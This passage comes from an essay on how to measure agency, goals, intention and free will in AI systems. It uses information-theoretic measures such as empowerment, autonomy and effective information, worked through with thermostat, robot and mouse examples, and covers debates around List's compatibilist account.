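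These models are now well behind the best. A more general limitation is that a model would score 0 if it always took the same action in the same state, however good the action was, because the action could be predicted from the state alone. Song and colleagues gave the models many different goals, which made them act differently in the same state, so some of the variation that EELMA measures comes from the people who set the tasks.

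### False control and useless control

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes two null cases, in which a sound calculation of empowerment should give 0. In the first, a system moves but has only one action, and its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two or three steps. In the second, an outside schedule determines what happens next, and the system's actions have no effect. The correct calculation again gives 0 bits, but mistaking the schedule for the system's action gives 1 bit.

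The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose a central timer controls the heating in a building, and a disconnected dial on the wall turns along with the timer. A visitor who watches the dial and the radiators will conclude that the dial controls the heating. Likewise, if a model's emails vary only because its users ask for different things, we may credit the model with control that the users have. We can test whether the dial controls the heating by turning it by hand, as with the broken thermostat that always heated the room to 20°.

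Real control may also be useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person. The person has one of four possible goals. With the first set, she can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. This gives her 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits of empowerment, but no switch helps with any of the goals. With the second set, she can achieve her goal, whichever of the four it is. Only 13 histories are possible (any of four goals at any of three steps, or none at all), so she has log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first set, which doesn't help her achieve her goal.

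They also consider goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. It is 0 bits for the useless switches and 2 bits for the useful controls, so it ranks them correctly. But suppose there are two goals, and the controls deliver the intended one nine times in ten and otherwise fail. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. It is still 0.9 bits if someone swaps the wires so that each goal produces the other result, although the person now never gets what she wants. The thermostat with crossed wires had the same problem.

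Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably achieve many different goals, both goal revelation and empowerment must be high. High empowerment, however, guarantees neither high goal revelation nor the ability to reliably achieve many goals. The researchers simulated 1,000 random environments, and even without useless switches or crossed wires, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 57.8% of the time. A measure of power therefore has to include what the options are good for, which we can't work out from their number alone.

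### Where the system ends

To calculate any of these quantities, we have to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings. This choice changes the values considerably. Abel and colleagues raised the same problem when they argued that agency is frame-dependent.

Suppose an accurate thermostat responds to the room one step late, and the room responds to the heating one step late. If the heating is off and the room is cold, the heating comes on, the room warms up, the heating goes off, the room cools down, and the cycle repeats. At a random moment, the four combinations of heating (on or off) and room temperature (warm or cold) are equally likely. A lamp next door, unrelated to the heating, stays either on or off all month, with equal probability.

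| What we count as the system | Autonomy (A) | Information flowing in |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The thermostat and the room | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The thermostat, the room and the lamp next door | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The thermostat alone has no autonomy, because the room determines whether it will be on or off. The thermostat and the room together run through their cycle without outside influence, so they have the most autonomy that a system with four states can have. Adding the lamp raises the score again, but only because the lamp's current state predicts its next one.

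Krakauer and colleagues showed in 2014 that neither autonomy measure can fall as the boundary widens. They suggest widening the boundary until the score stops rising. That would correctly leave out a lamp that flickered at random, but it would include the lamp next door. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a stricter rule, that any addition to an individual must make it worse at predicting itself, which would require a score that can fall.

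Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a file of notes records which of sixteen equally likely plans a model is following, and at each step the model reads the plan, carries out part of it and writes it back. The system has 4 bits of autonomy if it includes the notes, but 0 bits if the notes belong to the environment, because anyone who reads them knows which plan comes next. Csaky draws an even wider boundary and treats agency as a property of the person and the AI system together.

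Measured empowerment also depends on which observations are counted. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard version of their maze, where the agent also observes its own position, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, found a similar difficulty in measuring how much a system learns per unit of energy. If the boundary leaves out the energy needed to prepare blank memory, a system can seem almost infinitely efficient.

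The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle offers a way to find the boundary from the statistics of the system itself. According to this principle, anything that persists keeps itself within a limited range of states, and its internal states change as if they were predicting the causes of what it senses. A Markov blanket separates the inside from the outside. This is a set of variables through which all influence between the two must pass:

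I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

Once we know the state of the blanket, we learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. For the thermostat, the sensor and the heater form a blanket between the switch and the room, as long as nothing else connects them. If power cuts reset the switch and also cool the room, the sensor and the heater alone no longer form a blanket, so whether we find one depends on which variables we include.

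The formula is also symmetrical. If the sensor and the heater shield the switch from the room, they equally shield the room from the switch, so the formula cannot be used to tell which side is the agent.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a more basic criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical models, where they show which variables a researcher can safely ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and distinguish them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a thing and the rest of the world. A Pearl blanket belongs to a model whose variables someone chose. We need further philosophical assumptions to conclude that the world contains a matching boundary, and the mathematics doesn't provide them.

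Friston's defenders can reply that some boundaries are real. A cell membrane limits what gets in, and a good model of a cell will reflect this. But we know about the membrane from biology, and language models have nothing like it. The same weights may run on thousands of computers at once, and the notes may be stored on another company's server. We could draw one Markov blanket around a single conversation, another around the model and its tools, and a third around the company. As with semantic information, finding a boundary isn't enough to determine which system to hold accountable.

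### From control to agency

Tsiokos adds two conditions to control. An agent must be able to keep itself in a safe state with the resources it has, and a coarse description of it must remain stable while its smaller parts change. In one simulation, when the system lost the ability to repair damage, no state remained from which its actions could guarantee its safety. These conditions exclude a gust of wind, which can move things but soon disperses. They would probably still admit a bacterium, and perhaps a thermostat with a self-charging battery. Tsiokos says that the results establish nothing about goals or consciousness.

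Wilson and colleagues also require that an agent's actions follow from its beliefs and desires, be rational given its understanding of the world, and be explainable in those terms. Their simulated agents meet these requirements fairly easily because the researchers built in beliefs and preferences as separate, labelled parts. A language model has no such labels, so someone would first have to show that it has beliefs and preferences at all.

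Two hospital robots with the same wheels, standing in the same open square, both have 2.32 bits of empowerment. One chooses its moves at random. The other is taking medicine to a patient and goes round if the corridor is blocked. Only the second uses its options to reach a destination, and empowerment does not measure this difference. Control counts as agency only if the system chooses among the outcomes it could bring about because of what those outcomes are, and chooses differently when its actions would have different results. A robot can meet this requirement without understanding why the patient needs the medicine.

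Empowerment is more useful as evidence when it is zero than when it is positive. If nothing a robot could do would affect whether a patient gets her medicine, we shouldn't hold the robot accountable for the failure, unless it drove itself into the corner where it is stuck.

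## Measuring adaptivity, goals and intention

The robot that takes medicine to a patient has the same empowerment as the robot that wanders at random, so we need another measure to tell them apart. Some researchers look at whether a system changes its own rules. Others look for statistical traces that an intention might leave in behaviour, or measure how well a goal predicts what the system does.

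### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R at time t, where ε is random noise:

- Class I, reactive: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)
- Class II, stateful with a fixed rule: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)
- Class III, adaptive: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

A Class I system only scales its input, by a factor α that may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. Anyone who knows α can work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. A Class II system transforms its input irreversibly and may remember earlier inputs, but its rule T stays the same. A Class III system's output changes the rule it applies next. Kagan and colleagues put simple reflexes in Class I, electrical filters in Class II and networks of living neurons in Class III. They argue that every agent must belong to Class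 III, but that not everything in Class III is an agent.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class: a "thermostatic switch"; a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before; and a memristor that also slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline. When the input flipped back and forth between two values, the switch followed at once, the ordinary memristor lagged by a constant amount, and the adaptive one lagged a little more with each flip. They also plotted output against input for a smoothly varying signal. The switch produced straight lines, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop, and the adaptive memristor's loop drifted. A loop is a sign of memory, because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. The drift suggests that the rule relating input to output is changing.

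The simulations show that the three kinds of equation leave different traces, but a thermostat is a poor example of Class I. In the simulation, a clock turns the switch on and off regardless of the input, whereas a real thermostat responds to the temperature. Class I also requires that we can work out the temperature from the signal, but a real on/off thermostat sends the same signal at 12° as at 15°. That would move it to Class II, where Kagan and colleagues put "bang-bang" thermostats. But Class II requires memory, and an on/off thermostat that switches on and off at the same temperature has none, so it falls between the two classes.

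The Class III device is more like a thermostat than the classification suggests. It shifts its baseline whenever its average internal state moves away from a target the researchers chose, much as a thermostat responds when the room temperature moves away from 20°. Kagan and colleagues can accept this, since they don't claim that every Class III system is an agent. They also hold that moral status requires conscious agency, which their classes don't measure.

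Kagan and colleagues' claim that only Class III systems can be agents is harder to defend. Suppose a drug prevented any lasting change in a woman's brain for ten minutes but left her able to hold a thought in mind. She could still decide to leave a burning building. They could reply that the thoughts she holds in mind temporarily change how she responds, which keeps her in Class III. But then a language model with fixed weights seems to belong in Class III too. If a user teaches it an invented card game and it works out a strategy in its reply, it reads that reply before the next hand and plays differently as a result.

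As with Floridi and Sanders's conditions, the model's class depends on what we observe. It drops to a lower class if we count the whole conversation as its input. Kagan and colleagues would find that lower class hard to defend, because they put recurrent neural networks in Class III, and those networks carry an internal state from one step to the next and can also run with fixed weights.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe the difference better by distinguishing ways of adapting. A language model adapts through the context of a conversation, some robotic grippers update the parameters of their own policy, and people can also reflect on how they learn and change their approach. The boundaries may be less sharp, since a model that criticises its own strategy and drops it does something that at least resembles reflection.

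### Five measures of intention

A system can adapt without intending anything. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts try to detect intention from a record of a system's actions and the events around it, without assuming that the system has a mind or any particular goal. They take five features of intentional action from neuroscience and give each a formula. In these formulas, A is the next action, E is the set of events, and E_k is a single event.

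- **Conflict:** H(A | E), the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the present events. It is high when several responses compete.
- **Control:** i(a; e) = log₂ [p(a | e) / p(a)], which is negative when event e made action a less likely but the system did a anyway. For example, someone walking to work may see a $20 bill on the ground and keep going. The score adds up the negative values and drops the minus sign.
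- **Memory:** I(A; all earlier actions), the information that past actions carry about the next one.
- **Endogeny:** I(A; E_k | the previous action), which should be close to 0 for every single event, so that no one event triggers the action.
- **Complexity:** I(E; A) − I∪, the information that the events carry only in combination. I∪ is the least information they could carry together, given how each one separately relates to the action.

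Pandžić and colleagues consider an action intentional to the extent that it has high conflict, control, memory and complexity, and no single event predicts it. They stress that none of these five features is enough by itself.

An XOR gate shows how the last two work. It is a circuit with two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose each input is an independent toss of a fair coin. Knowing one input leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input alone carries 0 bits of information about the output. Together they determine the output and carry 1 bit. The gate therefore meets the conditions for endogeny and complexity but fails the other three, which seems a fair result because nobody thinks it has intentions. It fails them because both inputs together leave no uncertainty about the output, earlier outputs don't help to predict the next, and no single input makes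 any output less likely.

However, an equally mindless device that meets all five is easy to build. One example is a panel with three lamps. The first flickers at random. An XOR gate controls the second, using two switches that somebody sets by tossing coins. The third alternates between on and off, starting from an unknown state. A buzzer and a bell each sound about once in a thousand steps, and after either one the first lamp stays off nine times in ten. An "action" is the combined pattern of the three lamps.

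| Measure | Value for an intentional action | XOR gate | Three lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | 0 bits | About 2 bits |
| Control | Several distractions resisted | None | 2.32 bits each time the first lamp lights despite the buzzer or bell |
| Memory | High | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Endogeny (information from any single event) | About 0 | 0 bits | Less than 0.001 bits |
| Complexity | Very high | 1 bit | About 1 bit |

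Pandžić and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and more lamps of the same kinds would raise the scores for conflict, memory and complexity as far as we like. The panel doesn't intend anything, because its scores come from unrelated mechanisms. Its conflict and control scores come from chance, its memory score from alternation, and its complexity score from the gate. We expect one plan to explain why a person remembers what she was doing, takes account of her circumstances and ignores distractions. The five measures don't test whether the scores have a common source.

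Two of the conditions also pull against each other. If k is the number of possible actions, then for any set of events

H(A | E) + I(E; A) = H(A) ≤ log₂ k

The first term is conflict, and the second is the upper limit on complexity. The three lamps can show eight patterns, or 3 bits, which divide into about 2 bits of conflict and 1 of complexity. A doctor might have to choose between two drugs based on a combination of symptoms, and always choose correctly. If complexity is 1 bit, conflict must be 0, even if she thought hard about both drugs. She then lacks one of the supposed marks of intention because she responds reliably to the whole situation.

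Pandžić and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they calculate conflict only from present events, but complexity from both present and earlier events. A doctor who acts on yesterday's symptoms can therefore score highly on both measures. It is hard to see why her choice would be more intentional than that of a colleague who acts on today's symptoms.

Pandžić and colleagues predict how several kinds of artificial agent will score, but they haven't tested these predictions. They expect agents that plan with a model of their surroundings to score high on memory, endogeny and complexity, and agents that act at random or by reflex to score low on all three. The formula contradicts the prediction that random agents will score low on endogeny. No event carries any information about what a random agent will do, so a random agent meets the endogeny condition perfectly.

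### Weighing a goal against a rule

The lamps look less like an agent if we ask what they are trying to achieve, because no goal predicts their behaviour better than a description of their parts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this thought into a calculation. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent pursues a goal. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

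P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the same thing averaged over the possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It was also classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it ran in circles, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it followed the walls, a simple rule about turning predicted its path better, even though we might say that it "wants to avoid walls".

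After 100 random moves, the triangle had a 92% probability of being a device. Both explanations predicted the moves badly, but the calculation allows no third option, so the 92% means only that the device explanation did better than the other one.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". The rule "heat when the room is below the setting" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so observing the thermostat would never favour one over the other. They contrast the thermostat with the part of the go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Describing that part as a device takes a vast list of weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A language model also has a vast list of weights, so the method may favour describing it with a goal simply because the device description is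 so long. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that we can usually interpret a system as an agent in many different ways, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects.

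In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.7. If the mouse learns about the change and starts choosing left, that is good evidence that it was after the cheese all along rather than turning right out of habit.

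A thermostat fails this test. It responds correctly when we turn the dial, but if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they say that a finished reinforcement learning program, with its policy frozen, usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. This fits the view that we should consider designers when we ask who is accountable for what a machine does.

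A language model may be an exception. Suppose a model manages someone's files, and an engineer swaps the effects of the commands "archive" and "delete". If we tell the model about the swap, it can start using "delete" for the files it should keep, although its weights haven't changed. A harder test would be to make the swap without telling the model and let it see what happens to a few unimportant files. If it then changes its commands, but only when its task depends on what happens to the files, the results it expects are probably guiding its choice.

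The verdict still depends partly on which variables the researchers include. If they leave the cheese out of their diagram, the mouse's position will appear to be its goal. But they can often correct this kind of mistake with another experiment, such as moving the cheese.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

Kenton's test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure by how much a goal improves our predictions compared with guessing at random. For a single decision among k options, the score is

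G = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(action) − log₂ (1/k)]

where p_β(action) is the probability of the action for something that pursues the goal with reliability β. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese, when there are two directions to choose from, scores 1 bit. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A thermostat that makes the right decision about the heating nine times in ten scores 0.531 bits, which is also the information its signal carries about a room that is cold half the time.

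A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the reversed goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a minus sign. A high score is also easy to get by choosing a goal to fit the behaviour. Anything that behaves deterministically gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

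A low score may mean that a system lacks ability, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that measures them inaccurately. Suppose random choices give a tower of 14 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 0.75, because it gained 3 of the possible 4 cm over random choice. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in spring 2025 didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too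 few measurements. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. Those models are now far behind the best, but the distinction between lacking an ability and not using it still matters for blame, just as we judge a nurse who couldn't read a faulty dial differently from one who didn't bother to check it.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked an open model from OpenAI to find its way across a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the key distracted the model or whether picking up keys had become another goal. They also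 trained small programs to read the model's internal states, and recovered a rough map of the grid showing its own position and its destination. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so when it appears to make a mistake, it may still be pursuing its goal using an inaccurate map.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods can be objective, because we can always describe a goal more specifically. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too pessimistic. If we replace the cheese with nuts and the mouse loses interest, we learn something about the mouse and not just about our model. We may never find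 an exact description of its goal, but we can't give one for most human goals either.

### Good goals and goals of one's own

Suppose the hospital has a second delivery robot, identical to the first except that someone has filled its bottles with poison. It goes round the same obstacles, ignores the same distractions and reaches the same patients. Every formula above gives it the same score as the robot with the medicine, because the formulas depend on probabilities and on how well outcomes match a goal, not on whether the goal is worth pursuing. Tests that don't use information theory can also leave out whether the goal is worth pursuing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based partly on American case law, that grades AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and a careful poisoner could get top marks in all five.

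The measures also don't establish whether a goal is the system's own. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, the freedom to work out how to achieve a given goal, from autonomy in ends, which involves generating one's own goals. A robot that finds a new route to the ward shows only autonomy in means. Dung counts a system as highly autonomous if it can learn and develop goals that its designer didn't intend it to have, as cats do when they acquire new preferences. To apply this standard, we have to know what the designer intended, and we can't learn that from any record of the robot's movements.

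Even that history may not show whether a goal is an agent's own. If a fault in training leaves a robot with an urge to collect keys, the urge is new, but it hardly seems more the robot's own than its task of delivering medicine. A woman whose parents raised her to be honest didn't invent the goal of telling the truth, but it can still be hers.

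## Alternatives and control in a deterministic system

A woman whose parents raised her to be honest may have made honesty her own goal, but we can still ask whether she was ever able to lie. List builds this question into his account of free will. He holds that a person, animal or machine has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
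- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but someone who signs while drunk or under a compulsion does not. None of the conditions refers to consciousness or requires the power to break the laws of nature.

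### List's case for free will in AI

List thinks we have good reasons to describe many AI systems as intentional agents. He cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict text might acquire beliefs because accurate beliefs help with prediction, and Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that track places and dates. An internal map of where cities are is a fairly good candidate for a set of beliefs, but it is no evidence of desires, and List's definition requires both. He answers the objection that chatbots act only when prompted by comparing them to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it wakes up.

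His argument for alternatives is that we can't explain something as an agent's action without assuming that the agent had options. Political scientists who explain a vote assume that the voter could have picked another party, and that the voter compared the parties and chose on that basis. Similarly, we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. But we also ask why a bridge collapsed rather than staying up, without assuming that the bridge had options. The argument therefore depends on the car having compared its options against a goal, not just on the form of the question.

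For control, List asks whether a mental state is a "difference-making cause" of an action. Two counterfactuals must be true:

1. Without that mental state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that mental state, the person would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without the intention she would have kept her arm down, and with it she would have raised her arm wherever she was sitting. The exact state of her brain explains the action less well, because she would still have raised her arm without that exact state, for example if one neuron had fired a millisecond later. We could test a robot that delivers medicine in the same way. We would delete its goal of reaching bed 4 and see whether it stays put, then restore the goal, block a corridor and see whether it still reaches the bed.

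A thermostat passes both tests if we call the state of its sensor a belief that the room is cold, so requiring control doesn't rule it out. List discusses a similar problem with a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best one. We can describe the computer as choosing between alternatives, but we can also describe it as following a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice. List argues that we should ascribe free will to something only if treating it as a choice-maker explains its behaviour clearly better than a description without choice does. The thermostat fails this test. The chess computer is a harder case, as List concedes in a footnote, because we may have to mention its scoring function to state the rule, and the description would then still include a goal.

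### Counting alternatives in bits

The chess computer's program allows only one next move, so it is unclear how the computer could have alternatives. List's reply is that what is possible depends on the level of description. At the micro-level, we might describe the state of every switch in the computer. At the coarser macro-level, we might say only that it is "attacking the queen".

Suppose a system has two micro-states, a1 and a2, that look the same at the macro-level, where we call both of them A. From a1 it always goes to B, and from a2 it always goes to C. If a1 and a2 are equally likely, then

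H(next state | micro-state) = 0 bits

H(next state | A) = 1 bit

This system is deterministic, yet its macro-state is consistent with two futures. List (2012) makes the general argument in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. A person's physical state fixes her psychological state, but many physical states can underlie the same psychological state. Physics may therefore allow only one future even though her psychological state is consistent with several.

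Suppose B always leads back to a1 and C always leads back to a2. The system then alternates forever, either between A and B or between A and C, so anyone who remembers what it did last can predict what it will do next.

| What we know | Uncertainty about the next state |
|---|---|
| The system is in a1 | 0 bits |
| The system is in A | 1 bit |
| The system is in A and has just been in B | 0 bits |

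List counts an action as possible at a given time only if it belongs to some macro-level history that matches the actual one *up to that time*. By this definition, the system has alternatives only once, on its first visit to A. If it has been cycling forever, it has never had alternatives.

This limit applies to every deterministic system that receives nothing from outside. If S₁ is its first micro-state and M₁, M₂ and so on are its macro-states, then

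H(M₂, …, Mₙ | M₁) ≤ H(S₁ | M₁)

The first micro-state determines everything that follows, so later macro-level events can never provide more bits of new information than the macro-level description left out at the start. A system that faces 1,000 independent and evenly balanced forks needs at least 1,000 hidden bits. People easily meet this requirement, since a description of someone's beliefs and desires leaves out vast numbers of atoms. The limit is tighter for software, because programs often get their "random" numbers from a deterministic formula that starts from a number called a seed. If a language model uses a 64-bit seed and nothing else varies, it has at most 64 bits of openness, however much it writes.

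### A real fork or missing information

If someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about which side is up, but the coin has no alternatives left. The system in A might be like this, already in a1 or a2 without our knowing which. The entropy formula is the same whether a system has real alternatives or we just don't know its state, so we can't use it to distinguish the two.

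List can still distinguish the two. Which way up a coin lies is a macro-level fact that we would learn by lifting the cup. The difference between a1 and a2 doesn't appear at the macro-level until the system moves. So if several futures are consistent with every past and present macro-level fact, the openness is not just a gap in our macro-level knowledge. List adds that we should accept what our best theories of a subject assume, and that our best theories of human behaviour describe people as having options.

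He also appeals to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", on which the word's meaning depends on what we hold fixed. We can't fly, in view of our bodies, but we can fly from London to Paris, in view of the available transport. When we ask whether Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the whole physical history of the world.

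This seems right about how we talk, but critics doubt that it solves the problem. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* argues that List's account doesn't engage with the traditional debate and that determinism is still a worry. Suppose a nurse sees a vial fall. Her psychological state is consistent with her catching it, but a tiny clot in her brain is about to paralyse her arm. On the simple definition, it is possible for her to catch the vial, although she plainly can't. In a footnote, List considers adding that she must also succeed if she tries, which gives the right answer here. But an opponent of compatibilism will ask why a brain state that ensures she won't try is any less of an obstacle than the clot. The best reply is probably that the clot would stop her whatever she decided, whereas the other brain state is part of her deciding. This is a good reply, but it relies on how her decision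 comes about, and it would work just as well if her macro-state allowed only one future.

Another difficulty concerns the past. *No Easy Compatibilism* explains that compatibilists who keep the ability to do otherwise have usually denied either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and that many philosophers are unwilling to accept either denial. List's approach is meant to require neither. In our example, though, a system in a1 could have gone to C only if it had been in a2 instead. Its alternative future therefore requires a different micro-level past, which the macro-level description leaves out. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter, 2019) goes further, using a simple probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism implies that doing otherwise is impossible at the level of agents.

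List anticipates the complaint that he has merely defined free will into existence. He replies that beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, and few people doubt that they are real. If a paper in *Nature* reported that the universe is deterministic, we wouldn't release murderers from prison. This is a good reason to think that responsibility doesn't depend on physics. It is a weaker reason to think that responsibility depends on macro-level openness, since a compatibilist who thinks responsibility doesn't require alternatives at all would also keep murderers in prison.

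### Predictable people and predictable programs

List accepts that science could refute him by showing that psychology is itself deterministic. If someone's beliefs, desires and circumstances left only one possible action, she would have no free will in his sense. He thinks this is unlikely, because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in what people do.

A predictable agent can still have alternatives. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he still has a choice when the waiter arrives. If he ordered a soft drink 99 times in 100, his order would have 0.081 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. This difference does not measure how free he is. For List's purposes, it matters only whether the entropy is above zero, and it may be very low for a person with firm values.

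A language model at temperature zero has no alternatives if its macro-state includes the exact words of the prompt. Its internal states add none, because the prompt and the fixed weights determine them too. We can find alternatives only by describing the prompt more coarsely, for example by its meaning. Suppose we put Porter's dilemma to a model in many equally likely wordings, and it spares its "mother" in half of them and the pedestrians in the other half. Given only the meaning of the dilemma, the verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty.

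Alternatives that come from changes in wording are a poor sort of freedom. Anyone can read the wording on the screen, so it isn't hidden in the physics of the computer. The variation that gives the model alternatives is also an inconsistency that weakens the case for calling it an intentional agent. List could rightly reply that people are sensitive to wording too, but we usually regard that as a weakness in our judgement rather than the source of our freedom.

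### Sampling and choosing

Above temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Developers can have the model sample from all tokens, from a fixed number of the most probable ones, or from the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Keshet argues that none of this amounts to choice, because randomness makes the output less certain without making the model its author. If a model spares the pedestrians with probability 0.9, its verdict has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and a different random seed might reverse the verdict without changing how the model represents the dilemma.

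Keshet says the same about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several solutions before answering. A program might select the solution that comes up most often, but in Keshet's view the model doesn't recognise the solutions as competing reasons or endorse one as its own.

List would agree that chance is not free will, but a similar worry applies to his own account. If Martin Luther could really have recanted, as List maintains, his choice to stand firm seems to be a matter of chance. List replies by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it. Luther could have recanted, but he couldn't have fully endorsed doing so, because only standing firm fitted his beliefs and desires.

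An agent can also control an action that depends partly on chance. A woman who can't decide between two restaurants may toss a coin and drive to the one it selects. The coin determined where she went, but her intention to go there explains why she turned left at the lights. Similarly, a language model that controls a robot might pick the sentence "I'll take the stairs" at random and then plan the trip around it. We could replace it with "I'll take the lift" and see whether the later steps change. If they do, the sentence makes a difference in List's sense, even though the model picked it at random. Keshet is right that sampling doesn't make a model a chooser, but a model that samples could still be one. Keshet's case therefore rests on the separate claim that nothing a model writes means anything to the model.

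### Whether the macro-level does any causing

A sceptic about control might say that the voltages do all the work, and that a robot's "intention" is only a convenient summary of them. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, tries to show that the macro-level can have more causal influence than the micro-level beneath it. His measure is effective information. We set a system to each of its states equally often, see what it does next, and calculate

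EI = I(state we set; next state)

Because we set the states ourselves, the measure detects causes and not just correlations. A light switch that controls a bulb has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 positions that each set a different brightness has 8 bits.

Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. If we set each state a quarter of the time, the next state is 1 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, so the uncertainty about it is 0.811 bits. Knowing which state we set removes all of that uncertainty, so at the micro level it gives 0.811 bits of information about the next state. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 together, the system has two macro-states, each of which leads to itself. Setting each macro-state half the time gives 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of gain from grouping states "causal emergence".

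*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) gives a formula that explains where the gain comes from:

effective information = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism here measures how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and degeneracy measures how much different states lead to the same one. In our example, the micro-level has 2 bits of determinism and 1.189 bits of degeneracy, because three of its states lead to the same next state. The macro-level has only 1 bit of determinism but no degeneracy. Grouping can also remove noise. If states 1, 2 and 3 led to one another at random, the micro-level would still score 0.811 and the macro-level 1. Hoel compares this to error-correcting codes, which send fewer distinct messages but send them more reliably.

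One objection is that grouping the states changed how often we set each one. We set state 4 a quarter of the time at the micro-level and half the time at the macro-level. If we use the same weights at both levels, the gain disappears.

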